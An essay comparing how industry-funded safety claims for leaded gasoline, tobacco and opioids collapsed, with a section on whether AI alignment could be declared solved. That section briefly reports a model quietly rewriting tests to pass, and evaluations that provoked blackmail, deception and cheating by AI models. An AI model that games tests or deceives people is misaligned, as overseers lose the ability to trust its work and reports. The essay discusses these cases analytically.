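# What Broke Industry-Built Safety Claims in Leaded Gasoline, Tobacco and Opioids, and What Could Test a Claim That AI Alignment Is Solved

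## Three safety claims, and what it means for one to break

Many American experts, officials and customers long regarded leaded gasoline, cigarettes and prescription opioids as safe, or as not proven harmful. In each case the belief rested largely on evidence that the product's makers had paid for, selected or promoted. An industry-built safety consensus is wide agreement that rests largely on such evidence. Many sincere scientists can belong to one, and it could in principle turn out to be right.

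All three beliefs eventually collapsed, though some took much longer than others. Companies that build artificial intelligence may one day make a similar claim, that they have solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do what its developers and users intend. There is no agreement yet that alignment is solved, so we can look to the older cases to see how a safety claim gains authority.

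### Leaded gasoline

Engineers at General Motors found in the early 1920s that a small dose of tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from "knocking", which made more powerful engines practical. The fuel went on sale in February 1923. Lead was already a well-known industrial poison, and late in 1922 the US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, had written to the chemical company DuPont to ask about the danger to the public. Thomas Midgley, who led the discovery, answered that the question had received serious thought but that "no actual experimental data has been taken". General Motors paid the federal Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust, and by late summer 1924 the contract required the bureau to send its papers to the manufacturer for "comment, criticism, and approval" before publication (Rosner and Markowitz, *A 'Gift of God'?*, 1985).

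In five days of October 1924, five of the 49 people working at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in Bayway, New Jersey, died, and 35 more suffered tremors, palsies or hallucinations. Activists and reporters found at least two deaths at a General Motors site in Dayton, Ohio, and four at a DuPont plant in Deepwater, New Jersey. Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media* puts total deaths at 17 or more. The Bureau of Mines released its preliminary findings the day after the fifth Bayway death, and the New York Times reported them under the headline "No Peril to Public Seen in Ethyl Gas". New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned the fuel.

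Cumming opened the conference he had called for 20 May 1925 by telling the delegates that no federal law gave his service power over the additive, even if they found it harmful. The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records an argument about the burden of proof, meaning who must show what before anyone acts. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, estimated that a person on a busy street would inhale half a milligram of lead a day, half the dose that one authority considered almost certain to cause poisoning over time. Joseph Aub of Harvard wanted proof that the exhaust was not poisonous before sales resumed. Robert Kehoe, a physician whom General Motors had hired the year before, put the burden on those who claimed harm. He promised that the companies would stop distribution at once if anyone showed that "an actual hazard" existed. Until then, he argued, nobody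 should discard so useful a material "on the basis of opinions".

Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, explains that this generous-sounding promise risked little for the industry because critics had to meet a standard of proof that the industry set, for a harm that would take years to demonstrate, while the industry controlled most of the data. A committee of seven experts examined 252 drivers, garage hands and factory workers, some of them exposed to leaded fuel and some not. After seven months it reported that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, but warned that wider use might bring dangers it had been unable to detect and urged the government to keep studying. The Public Health Service declined to pay for further study. The lead industry paid instead, and much of the work went to a laboratory it had built for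 Kehoe, whose salary it also paid. The press treated the committee's finding as showing that the fuel was safe.

### Cigarettes

The tobacco companies started from a worse position because the evidence against their product was already public. In 1953 Ernst Wynder, Evarts Graham and Adele Croninger produced tumours in mice by painting cigarette tar on their shaved backs. *Life* and *Time* covered the experiment, and tobacco shares fell. On 14 December the heads of the largest American manufacturers, except Liggett, met at the Plaza Hotel in Manhattan. They agreed to run advertisements, issue press releases, cultivate science writers and call for "more research" into what they presented as an open controversy, according to Proctor's *The history of the discovery of the cigarette–lung cancer link* (2012). *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that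 John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm, had persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it.

The result appeared on 4 January 1954 as "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. A summary in the tobacco litigation archive, *Jan. 4, 1954*, lists 14 companies and trade associations as sponsors and gives an estimated audience of 43 million. Most of the advertisement's argument, in the text that PBS reproduces, consists of doubts. The sponsors said that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities did not agree on one, that nobody had proved smoking was a cause, and that the statistics could equally well point to other aspects of modern life. They stated their belief that cigarettes "are not injurious to health" only after raising these doubts.

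The same sponsors set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund studies. Kehoe had named a condition under which sales would end, though it was hard to meet. The cigarette makers promised only to keep investigating, so no finding, however bad, would oblige them to stop selling. Proctor judges the campaign a success because cigarette consumption per person recovered after dipping in 1953. The recovery is evidence for his view but doesn't prove it, since addiction would also have drawn smokers back.

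### Prescription opioids

Doctors already feared opioids, so the makers needed a positive claim. They claimed that patients who take opioids for pain rarely become addicted. The most famous support for this was a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in January 1980, from Jane Porter, a graduate student, and Hershel Jick, a drug specialist at Boston University. They had searched the records of 39,946 hospital inpatients, of whom 11,882 had received a narcotic. Among those with no history of addiction, they found four recorded cases, or about one in 3,000. But this count includes only cases that hospital staff happened to record, mostly during brief stays, so it doesn't show how often people become addicted when they take the drugs at home for months or years.

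The letter's influence peaked later. In 1996 Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin, a long-acting opioid. The same year, two American pain societies issued a consensus statement that gave opioids a role, possibly as a first-line treatment, in chronic pain unrelated to cancer, according to *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle*. Citations of the letter more than doubled in 1996, the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* notes. Purdue also gave its sales force a template reply for doctors who worried about addiction, which misdescribed how long Porter and Jick's patients had taken the drugs. Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024), in *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, found that template in the industry's files. They traced 15 scientific articles through 3,666 documents, including sales training,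 company-sponsored courses for doctors, and textbooks. Groups outside the industry also repeated the claims, in some cases perhaps without knowing how little evidence the original papers offered.

In 2017 the Toronto drug-safety researcher David Juurlink and four colleagues counted 608 citations of the letter. According to The Daily Beast's *How a Doctor's Letter Kicked Off America's Opioid and Heroin Crisis*, 439 of the citing articles (72.2%) used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare, and 491 (80.8%) did not say that the patients were in hospital. The journal attached a warning to the letter, and Jick said he was "essentially mortified" at how drug companies had used it. Even when reporting the correction, CBS News wrongly wrote that nearly 40,000 patients had been given the drugs, when only about a third of them had.

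It is less clear how much damage the letter did on its own. Juurlink called its role "difficult to overstate". *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis* (Becker and Fiellin, 2017) considers it unlikely that the letter alone had a profound effect on care. The company files support Becker and Fiellin's view, because they show that companies had many weak papers to draw on. Without the letter, the industry would probably have relied more on the others.

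### The four layers of a consensus

These beliefs usually didn't break in a single year, because a consensus has at least four layers. The first is how far specialists agree about the evidence. The second is what practitioners and the public believe, often at second hand. The third is official government rules. The fourth is liability imposed by courts or legal settlements, which makes a company pay for harm or change its conduct. Any of these can change while the others stay the same.

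Tobacco came apart slowly. Proctor considers the scientific case closed by the end of the 1950s, after studies of smokers, animal experiments, pathology and chemistry had all pointed the same way. The American Cancer Society's board had acknowledged a link between smoking and lung cancer "without dissent" in 1954. In a Gallup poll that same year, only 41% of Americans said that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. Doctors were hardly ahead of them. When the society polled US physicians in 1960, a third agreed that smoking was "a major cause" of the disease, and 43% still smoked regularly. (The word "major" may have cost some agreement, so the two polls are not strictly comparable.)

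Official recognition came with the Surgeon General's 1964 report, which Proctor calls "a kind of scientific anticlimax". Liability took far longer. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts that the 1998 settlement between US states and the big cigarette companies dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research and two other industry research bodies, and that a federal court ruling in 2006 barred the companies from rebuilding them. So the committee that the industry created in 1954 to study the question lasted roughly forty years after scientists had answered it. In 1960, a cancer researcher could have correctly said that the industry's claim had been refuted, but most doctors would still have disagreed.

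### What "alignment is solved" could mean

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. An automatic process adjusts an enormous set of internal numbers until the model predicts human writing well, and further training rewards the answers and actions that the developers prefer. The resulting model can be very capable without anyone being able to tell from these numbers what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. Alignment means that an AI system reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. It is distinct from ability. A model asked to make a program pass its tests might repair the program or quietly rewrite the tests, and rewriting the tests can take just as much skill.

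Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* explains why some researchers have become more hopeful about this. As recently as 2019, leading figures in the field were debating whether anyone could get an AI to understand human values. Models that learn from vast quantities of human text seem to pick up much of that understanding. Developers have also released models in small steps, which lets them correct mistakes as they go. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who quit a safety job after concluding that there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work, relies heavily on the argument that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. This argument holds only if people notice the failures. The makers of leaded gasoline had decades of chances to learn, but they learned little about the exhaust because the harm was slow and almost nobody independent was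 looking for it.

Anyone who announced that alignment was solved could mean one of three quite different things.

The modest reading is that today's models behave well. Outsiders with enough access can check this through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and through records of ordinary use. Results so far are mixed, and researchers who set out to provoke misbehaviour have found blackmail, deception and cheating.

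A much stronger reading is that current methods will keep working for far more capable models. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger said the crucial problem was overseeing systems smarter than humans. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, expects that with very superhuman models "lots of stuff starts breaking down". Models have improved a great deal since those interviews, which makes the question more urgent, but a decisive test would need the future systems themselves.

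People could easily take proof of the modest reading as proof of the stronger one. Something similar happened in 1926, when the committee on leaded gasoline reported on the conditions it had studied and warned that others might arise, but the public took its finding as a general assurance. Readers of Porter and Jick likewise applied a finding about short hospital stays to years of treatment at home.

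The last reading is that the remaining risk is below some stated limit. This requires a number, a way to estimate it, and agreement on how much risk is tolerable, and all three are missing. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his personal estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Greenblatt has written that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and serious investment in safety. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, and averaging them would be meaningless because they describe different outcomes under different assumptions. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks companies would have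 to make their systems "millions of times safer" to reach the level of risk that people accept from nuclear reactors.

At the end of 2026, there is no consensus that alignment is solved. Garriga-Alonso comes closest to asserting the stronger reading. Leike is fairly optimistic but rejects the word "solved": "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved."

### Does the tobacco comparison fit?

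Leike, Hubinger and Amodei all work for a company that builds the systems they are worried about. AI developers often warn about their products while also reassuring the public, whereas the cigarette makers' 1954 newspaper advertisements did not warn that smoking might kill a large share of the public. Critics disagree about how to interpret the developers' mix of warning and reassurance.

Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, thinks the comparison with tobacco largely holds. AI companies carry out a large share of AI safety research and have grown more secretive about the results. Meta reportedly submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public benchmark instead of the version it released. Universities are not clearly independent either. A 2020 study of a few prestigious ones found that 88% of AI faculty had at some point taken money from, or worked for, large technology companies,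 though these ties don't by themselves show bias. Hiscott worries most about the demand for proof of harm before any precaution, which is essentially Kehoe's rule. But Hiscott grants that the analogy has limits, since some AI leaders do stress the dangers, and offers a cynical explanation, that they may want to look like the only people who can manage those dangers.

That explanation is the whole argument of *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). Kayser-Bril argues that tobacco companies responded to evidence of present harm by asking for more research, whereas AI executives change the subject to future catastrophe. Several of them called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none observed it. At the time, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing problems such as discrimination and deepfakes.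 By September, the president of the European Commission was repeating warnings of extinction and praising the industry's voluntary rules.

I don't think the sequence of dates can carry that much weight.

Executives could have had both motives, or could have believed what they said. The theory also does not easily explain someone like Russell, an academic who wants regulation and argues that safe AI will not arrive without it. The tactic of admitting one danger while denying another is also older than Kayser-Bril suggests. At the 1925 conference, Kehoe readily agreed that concentrated tetraethyl lead was hazardous, and cited Ethyl's withdrawal of small cans of it from garages as a reason to trust the company about the diluted fuel.

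That precedent matters more for a future claim than motive does. A developer that had warned of disaster for years, sincerely or not, would be very persuasive when it announced that the danger had passed, because it would have credibility that the tobacco companies never had.

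## Independent measurement: how Clair Patterson showed that "normal" lead was pollution

Robert Kehoe's defence of leaded gasoline rested on measurements of lead in workers at General Motors' Dayton plant. He found lead both in those who handled tetraethyl lead and in a comparison group who did not, and concluded that it was a "normal" constituent of the human body. Critics objected that the comparison group also worked in a lead plant. Kehoe then travelled to a village outside Mexico City, where he found lead in the residents and their dishes. Needleman (1998) points out in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that the villagers cooked in and ate from lead-glazed pottery. Kehoe knew about the glaze but dismissed it.

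Neither group could show how much lead a person would carry if nobody had ever mined the metal. Comparing heavily and lightly exposed people can reveal a difference between them, but it doesn't establish that baseline. If everyone a researcher can test has already taken in mined lead, their average level looks natural.

Clair Patterson, the geochemist who found the mistake, was trying to work out the age of the Earth. Uranium turns into lead at a known rate, so the proportion of lead to uranium in a rock gives its age. Iron meteorites contain no uranium, so they preserve the lead present when the solar system formed. Patterson's supervisor had promised him that the measurements would be "duck soup", according to the University of Chicago Magazine's *Immeasurable*, but his samples picked up stray lead whenever he exposed them to air. He learned to keep that lead out, calculated an age of 4.55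 billion years, and then looked for where the stray lead came from.

### Keeping the laboratory out of the sample

Very clean samples are easy to contaminate. In an article for the magazine Scientist and Citizen (1968), Patterson reported that Greenland snow from about 1750 held about 0.02 micrograms of lead per kilogram. He put the lead in American city air at about 1.3 micrograms per cubic metre, so fifteen litres of city air contained about as much lead as a kilogram of the old snow. Acids, water, glassware and tools could also add lead to a sample.

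A dirty laboratory adds roughly the same amount of lead to every sample it handles. This barely changes the measurement of a poisoned worker's blood, but the added lead can far exceed what was originally in a very clean sample. Clean samples therefore appear to contain typical amounts of lead, and a chemist who doesn't suspect contamination will find a similar background level everywhere and may well call it natural.

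Patterson filtered the air of his laboratory and had his staff work in gowns and masks. He purified the water and redistilled commercial chemicals because he did not trust their purity. He took these precautions before measuring anything because even the best instrument cannot distinguish lead that was already in a sample from lead that contaminated it in the laboratory.

Patterson used a mass spectrometer. It gives atoms an electric charge and sends them through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of lighter atoms more. Lead has four common isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different weights (204, 206, 207 and 208). The spectrometer separates them so that a chemist can compare their amounts.

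Patterson measured the amount of lead in a sample by isotope dilution. He added a tiny, known quantity of lead with an unusual mix of isotopes, let it blend with the sample's own lead, then extracted some of the blend and measured its isotopes. If the blend contained three parts of sample lead to one part of added lead, the sample had held three times as much lead as he added. Losing some lead during extraction didn't change the result, because he lost both kinds in the same proportion.

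The isotopes can also point to a source. Uranium-238 decays into lead-206 and uranium-235 into lead-207, so the ratios of lead's four isotopes in an ore depend on how much uranium the lead was once near, and for how long. These ratios often differ between ores from different places. Smelting the lead, turning it into a fuel additive and burning it in an engine all change its chemistry but barely change the ratios. However, the method can't distinguish two products made from the same ore, and lead blended from several mines has ratios between those of its sources.

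### Sea water, mountain snow and the 1965 paper

Patterson and M. Tatsumoto of the US Geological Survey found much more lead at the surface of the ocean off southern California than further down. Patterson and the chemist Tsaihwa Chow saw the same pattern on voyages across the Pacific. Bernhard Schaule and Patterson later measured about fourteen times as much lead at the surface of the northeast Pacific as at 3,500 metres, according to *Lead depth profiles*, a table from MBARI, an ocean research institute in California.

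Surface water mixes into the deep ocean very slowly, so higher lead concentrations near the surface suggest that the lead arrived recently and from above. Strontium-90 and caesium-137, which were known to come from atomic bomb tests, showed a similar pattern. Barium, a metal with little industrial use, instead increased with depth. Barium was an imperfect comparison because two metals can behave differently in sea water, and the depth profiles could not show whether the lead came from gasoline or smelters.

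Isotopes narrowed down the source of the lead. In the winter of 1962–63, Patterson and Tatsumoto collected snow 7,000 feet up Mount Lassen in northern California. The isotopes in its lead matched those in air from Los Angeles, 500 miles to the south, and in gasoline that Chow had bought in San Diego, according to Caltech's *Getting the Lead Out*. They did not match those in lead from prehistoric sediment off the California coast. Leaded gasoline was the obvious candidate because cars released its lead as fine particles that could travel a long way, though the isotopes could not rule out another product made from the same ores.

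Patterson brought this work together in a long article in the *Archives of Environmental Health* in September 1965. The editor had asked him only for an editorial. Kehoe, one of the reviewers, called the article's biological inferences "remarkably naive" but recommended publishing it so that Patterson would expose his faults publicly. He also admitted that the issue could not be ignored.

The article's main claim was that the average American suffered "severe chronic lead insult". To support it, Patterson needed to know how much lead people had carried before industry, but he had no people from that time to test. He used metals such as calcium, strontium and barium instead. Industry had not spread these the way it had spread lead, so their levels in plants and animals had probably changed little. He compared how they pass from rock into food and bodies to estimate how much lead would have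 reached people without industry. Kehoe complained that Patterson had left out metals that did not fit the pattern.

| | Natural level (Patterson's estimate) | Typical US level in the 1960s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| City air, micrograms per cubic metre | 0.0005 | 1.3 | 2,600 |
| Food, parts per million | 0.01 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Blood, micrograms per decilitre | 0.25 | 25 | 100 |
| Whole body, milligrams | 2 | 200 | 100 |

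In the best-known version of the air comparison, as Nriagu recounts, Patterson used a rounder city level of about 1.0 microgram per cubic metre and divided it by his natural level of 0.0005, which gives a 2,000-fold rise. Los Angeles, at 2.5 micrograms, would be 5,000 times the natural level. Patterson said plainly that his natural level was an estimate and could not be given as much weight as a direct observation. But even if he had underestimated the natural level tenfold, city air would still have held 200 times as much lead as natural air.

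People's absorption of lead rose by far less than 2,000 times, because most of their natural intake came from food. Patterson estimated that a city dweller ate about 400 micrograms of lead a day and absorbed 5% of it, or 20 micrograms. The same person breathed 20 cubic metres of air a day, containing 26 micrograms of lead, and absorbed 40% of that, or about 10. Food therefore supplied fifteen times as much lead as air did, but only twice as much of it reached the blood. With drinking water, the total absorbed by a non-smoker came to 31 micrograms a day, against roughly 1 microgram in the estimated natural state. That is a thirtyfold rise, whereas he put the rise in lead stored in the body at a hundredfold, and the difference gives some idea of how approximate the estimates were.

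*Lead*, a Caltech magazine article from October 1965, reported that average blood lead was already between a third and a half of the level that doctors associated with poisoning.

### Greenland ice and canned tuna

Polar snow offered something closer to direct observation, because it settles in annual layers that rarely melt, and each layer keeps what was in the air when it fell. In 1965, Patterson's team cut blocks from the walls of a tunnel at Camp Century, an American research station under the Greenland ice. They wore plastic suits and used acid-washed steel tools. The station had contaminated the snow around it since 1954, so to sample snow from recent years they drove hundreds of kilometres upwind and dug a trench fifty feet deep.

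The lead rose from about 20 micrograms per ton of snow in 1750 to 50 in 1860, 80 in 1940, 120 in 1950 and 210 in 1965. The team ran about 400 analyses over four years to get sixteen points on the curve. Patterson blamed his own sampling for the considerable scatter in the points, because nobody on the team had known that lead varied with the season, and some samples contained too much winter or summer snow.

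Sea salt and calcium in the same snow had barely changed in two centuries, which counts against the explanation that a windier or dustier climate raised the lead naturally. In Antarctica, far from most industry, even the highest reading was about equal to the lead in Greenland ice from 800 BC. This comparison is a little weaker because Chow, Patterson and Murozumi (1969), in *Chemical Concentrations of Pollutant Lead Aerosols, Terrestrial Dusts, and Sea Salts*, found about ten times more dust in Greenland ice than in Antarctic ice. But dust could not explain much of the lead, since Murozumi and Patterson had calculated in an earlier paper that Greenland snow from before 1904 already held a thousand times more lead than natural dust would bring.

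That calculation also complicates the case against gasoline. Leaded fuel did not go on sale until 1923, so smelters must have caused the earlier pollution, and Murozumi and Patterson thought that lead from gasoline might not have exceeded lead from smelters until the late 1940s. Lead in the ice had been rising since long before 1923, and it rose much faster after 1940, as Americans burned more leaded fuel. The University of Chicago Magazine oversimplifies this history when it describes a sudden increase in atmospheric lead from about 1923.

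Old ice can pick up lead from the drill that extracts it. Ng and Patterson (1981), in *Natural concentrations of lead in ancient Arctic and Antarctic ice*, checked for this by chiselling five ancient core sections layer by layer from the outside in. If the drill had contaminated the ice, lead concentrations would fall toward the centre.

By then Patterson also suspected that other laboratories were contaminating their samples. Settle and Patterson (1980) reported in *Lead in Albacore* that canned tuna contained 10,000 times the natural concentration of lead, and that analytical error had hidden this for decades. If a laboratory contaminates fresh fish with its own lead, it will find little difference between fresh and canned fish and conclude that the can is harmless.

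Settle and Patterson argued that biologists experimenting on cells had repeated Kehoe's mistake of using controls that were themselves exposed to lead. The chemicals, nutrients and supposedly lead-free controls all contained lead far above natural levels, so nobody had observed how cells work without it.

Cleaner measurements also lowered the baseline. In the 1960s, Patterson had estimated that natural food contained 0.01 parts per million of lead, but the 1980 estimate was below 0.002. Typical American skeletons held 500 times as much lead as the bones of Peruvians who had lived 1,800 years earlier. If these later figures were right, his original hundredfold estimate was too low.

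### Two witnesses before the Senate

Kehoe and Patterson both testified before Senator Edmund Muskie's subcommittee on air and water pollution in June 1966. Surgeon General William Stewart had already told the subcommittee that low exposures to lead might cause subtle harm, particularly to children and pregnant women. Kehoe testified on 9 June and said he had been medical director of Ethyl, which sold the additive, until 1958. Patterson testified about a week later.

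Kehoe told the senators that lead was "an inevitable element in the surface of the earth" and that people had never been able to avoid absorbing it. Patterson said that nature circulated about 10,000 tons of lead a year, while industry released millions of tons.

Kehoe and Patterson disagreed about whether exposure was rising. Kehoe said that lead in Cincinnati's air and people had not increased in thirty years and had perhaps fallen. Patterson replied that the back of the page Kehoe had quoted from gave figures from a separate national monitoring network, and that these showed lead in Cincinnati's air rising. Needleman adds that the early Cincinnati surveys had sampled more industrial sites than the later ones, which could have produced a false decline. Under questioning, Kehoe conceded that more cars would put more lead into the air overall, and that his conclusion about Cincinnati was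 only tentative for the future.

Kehoe and Patterson disagreed less about how much lead people absorbed from the air. According to the U.S. Senate transcript *Air Pollution Abatement* (1966), Kehoe estimated that an average person absorbed about 30 micrograms a day from food and drink and 20 to 30 from the air. This gave air a larger share than Patterson's figures did, but Kehoe concluded that food and drink were "still the more important side".

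Kehoe and Patterson disagreed more fundamentally about what counted as harm. Kehoe treated lead poisoning as an illness that a person either had or didn't have. He had never seen a case begin with less than 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, about three times the American average. Patterson answered that the body responds to a poison along a continuum, with classical lead poisoning at one end. He argued that lower levels could have effects that no doctor could recognise or trace to lead.

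Muskie asked Kehoe whether he was certain that lead did no harm below the level of poisoning. "Not certain about it", Kehoe answered, but he added that he had more experience in the field than anybody else alive. Needleman, who went on to study lead's effects on children and admired Patterson, quotes only the boast and omits Kehoe's admission of uncertainty. Kehoe was hardly tentative elsewhere, though. When Muskie asked whether a completely harmless substitute for lead would be better for health, Kehoe resisted the question several times before agreeing that he would gladly trade a risk for certain safety.

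Muskie also asked Patterson whether it was logical to sort lead levels into natural, typical and contaminated. "Not if your purpose is to sell lead", he said. He then criticised the US Public Health Service for working with the industry on a three-city survey that had failed to make this distinction.

### What a high burden could not prove

Kehoe had a good reply. He told the subcommittee that the "mere abundance" of lead did not in itself threaten anyone, because the danger depended on how much the body could tolerate. A hundredfold rise from a trivial amount might still be trivial. In thirty years of watching lead workers, he had detected no poisoning, shortened lives or hidden injury at the exposures he considered safe. He accepted that this was not absolute proof but thought it was pretty good evidence.

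Patterson argued that humans had not had time to evolve a tolerance for heavy lead exposure, because they had lived with it for only a few thousand years. That is a sound reason to suspect harm, but it doesn't show at what dose harm begins or what kind of harm to expect. Geochemistry could not answer those questions, which required measurements of people's health.

But Kehoe's evidence was weak on the same question, because it came mostly from people fit enough to work. He told the senators that his estimate of how much lead a person could safely eat was for "a young healthy adult" and not the whole population. Studying workers could reveal little about how lead affected the children Stewart was worried about. In 1968 the introduction to Patterson's article in Scientist and Citizen called the effect of low exposure the most important question and said nobody could yet answer it clearly.

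Patterson changed the starting point of the argument. Most people had taken "normal" lead to mean an average level, and had assumed that an average level was natural and harmless. He insisted on calling average levels "typical" and used "natural" only for levels before industrial contamination. After that, an average blood lead level could no longer serve as evidence of safety.

Other researchers then took up the question. Herbert Stokinger, a government toxicologist who was a friend of Kehoe's and an opponent of Patterson's, regretted that the journal had published the 1965 paper but wrote that it had "furnished the requisite fire" for a large and necessary programme of research. Two years later, John Goldsmith and Alfred Hexter of California's health department drew partly on Kehoe's own experiments to show that blood lead rose predictably with lead in the air.

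Specialist opinion changed unevenly. As late as 1972, a National Academy of Sciences report found no conclusive evidence that airborne lead below 2 micrograms per cubic metre added to blood lead. A second academy committee, in 1980, included Patterson and considered his views respectfully, but he disagreed with the majority so strongly that he wrote a dissenting chapter.

Patterson's measurements did not supply the legal case for removing lead from gasoline. Bridbord and Hanson, the Environmental Protection Agency officials mainly responsible for drafting its 1973 rule, explain why in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009). The agency took seriously the likelihood that Patterson was right, but its main difficulty was that nobody could translate his findings into the effect of a particular amount of lead in gasoline.

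Patterson estimated that a city non-smoker absorbed 31 micrograms of lead each day. About 10 came from the air, nearly all of that from gasoline. Another 20 came from food, where exhaust fallout mixed with lead from solder, insecticides and glazes in proportions he could not determine. Gasoline might therefore have caused anywhere from a third of the exposure to most of it, and a regulator needed to know its share to justify a limit in grams per gallon.

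The agency also worried about a court challenge. The lead industry had spent years attacking Patterson's studies, and if the rule had cited them, people would have seen them as its main foundation. A successful challenge to one scientist's work could then have overturned the whole regulation. The agency instead based its case on a broad set of newer studies, including work on lead in dust and dirt and its link to lead in children's blood.

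## Population studies: how smoking was shown to cause lung cancer

Clair Patterson's chemical measurements could show that Americans carried far more lead than natural levels, but not who fell ill because of it. Researchers studying cigarettes started from the illness. Doll and Hill noted in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950) that recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947.

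The recorded rate of lung cancer had climbed as fast in the countryside as in the cities with the best diagnostic facilities, so better diagnosis could not explain the whole increase, although some doctors thought it did. Those who accepted that the rise was real mostly blamed either cigarettes or dirtier air from cars, tarred roads and coal fires. Both had increased over the same decades, along with much else in modern life, so researchers had to compare individuals rather than national trends to find the cause.

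Richard Doll, a physician, and Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician, investigated the causes of lung cancer for Britain's Medical Research Council. Both men smoked. Thun (2005) recounts in *When truth is unwelcome* that they expected road tar and exhaust fumes to be more likely causes than smoking.

### Two non-smokers among 649 patients

In a case-control study, researchers question people who have a disease and similar people who don't about their past, then compare the answers. Doll and Hill arranged for twenty London hospitals to notify them of cancer patients between April 1948 and October 1949. For each lung cancer patient, an interviewer looked for a patient without cancer who was of the same sex, in the same five-year age group and usually in the same hospital. Doll and Hill defined a smoker as anyone who had ever smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year.

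| Men | Smokers | Non-smokers | Smokers per non-smoker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 649 lung cancer patients | 647 | 2 | 323.5 |
| 649 patients without cancer | 622 | 27 | 23.0 |

Nearly all the men in both groups smoked, so the percentages of smokers (99.7% and 95.8%) look similar. The last column gives the odds of being a smoker in each group. Dividing 323.5 by 23.0 gives an odds ratio of about 14.

If 649,000 men had the same habits as the comparison group, 622,000 would smoke and 27,000 wouldn't. If 649 of them developed lung cancer, and 647 of these smoked, as in the hospitals, the risk would be 1.04 per thousand for smokers and 0.074 per thousand for non-smokers. The relative risk, which is how many times as likely the disease is among exposed people as among unexposed people, would be about 14. A case-control study can't measure either risk directly, because the researcher decides how many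 sick and healthy people to interview. But when a disease is rare, the odds ratio comes very close to the relative risk.

The figure of 14 is imprecise because it depends on only two men, the non-smokers with lung cancer. If the interviewers had met four such men, the ratio would have been about 7. A standard modern calculation gives a plausible range of roughly 3 to 59. The link itself was much more certain than its size, because chance alone would produce a table this lopsided less than once in a million times. Heavier smoking was also associated with more lung cancer. Among the men who smoked, 26.0% of the lung cancer patients had smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, against 13.5% of the comparison group.

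Ernst Wynder had started a similar study in the United States while still a medical student. Evarts Graham, the eminent surgeon who gave him access to patients, smoked heavily and doubted that the study was needed. Wynder and Graham found that 1.3% of 605 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14.6% of other hospital patients of similar age. These percentages imply an odds ratio of about 13. Thun gives a figure of nearly 7 without showing the calculation, but even a ratio of 7 is hard to explain by careless interviewing.

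Careless or prejudiced interviewing was still the obvious worry. Doll and Hill had hoped to hide from their interviewers which cancer a patient had, but the interviewers nearly always found out. Anyone who suspected cigarettes might have pressed the lung cancer patients harder about their smoking. Doll and Hill could test for this because the interviewers had wrongly believed that 209 patients had lung cancer. If the interviewers had been inflating the answers, these patients should have looked like heavy smokers too. Instead, their recorded smoking habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer.

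Patients with lung cancer could also have exaggerated how much they smoked. Most did not know they had cancer, but they knew something was wrong with their chests and might have blamed their smoking. Yet patients with other chest diseases, who had the same reason to exaggerate, reported about as much smoking as the other patients without lung cancer.

Smoke should do more damage if people inhale it, but 61.6% of the lung cancer patients who smoked said they inhaled, compared with 67.2% of the comparison group. Doll and Hill acknowledged that this result was puzzling but still concluded that smoking was an important cause of lung cancer, partly because they could not imagine anything else that would both lead people to smoke and give them cancer 20 to 50 years later.

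### Asking first and waiting for the deaths

In a cohort study, researchers record what people do and then follow them to see who falls ill. Because the record is made first, a later illness cannot distort people's memory of what they did. The method also gives actual death rates and can pick up diseases that nobody was looking for. But it needs many people, because even among heavy smokers only a small fraction die of lung cancer in any one year.

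Doll and Hill chose to study doctors, who had to keep their details up to date on the medical register and so were easy to trace. In October 1951 they posted a short questionnaire to 59,600 doctors, and about 41,000 replied, according to *The British Doctors' Study (1951–2001)*.

The first results appeared in 1954. *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Burney, 1959), a review by the US Surgeon General, later gave fuller figures from the study of doctors. After four and a half years, 1,714 of the male doctors aged 35 and over had died, 84 of them from lung cancer. The yearly death rate from lung cancer was 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for heavy smokers, about 24 times the rate for non-smokers.

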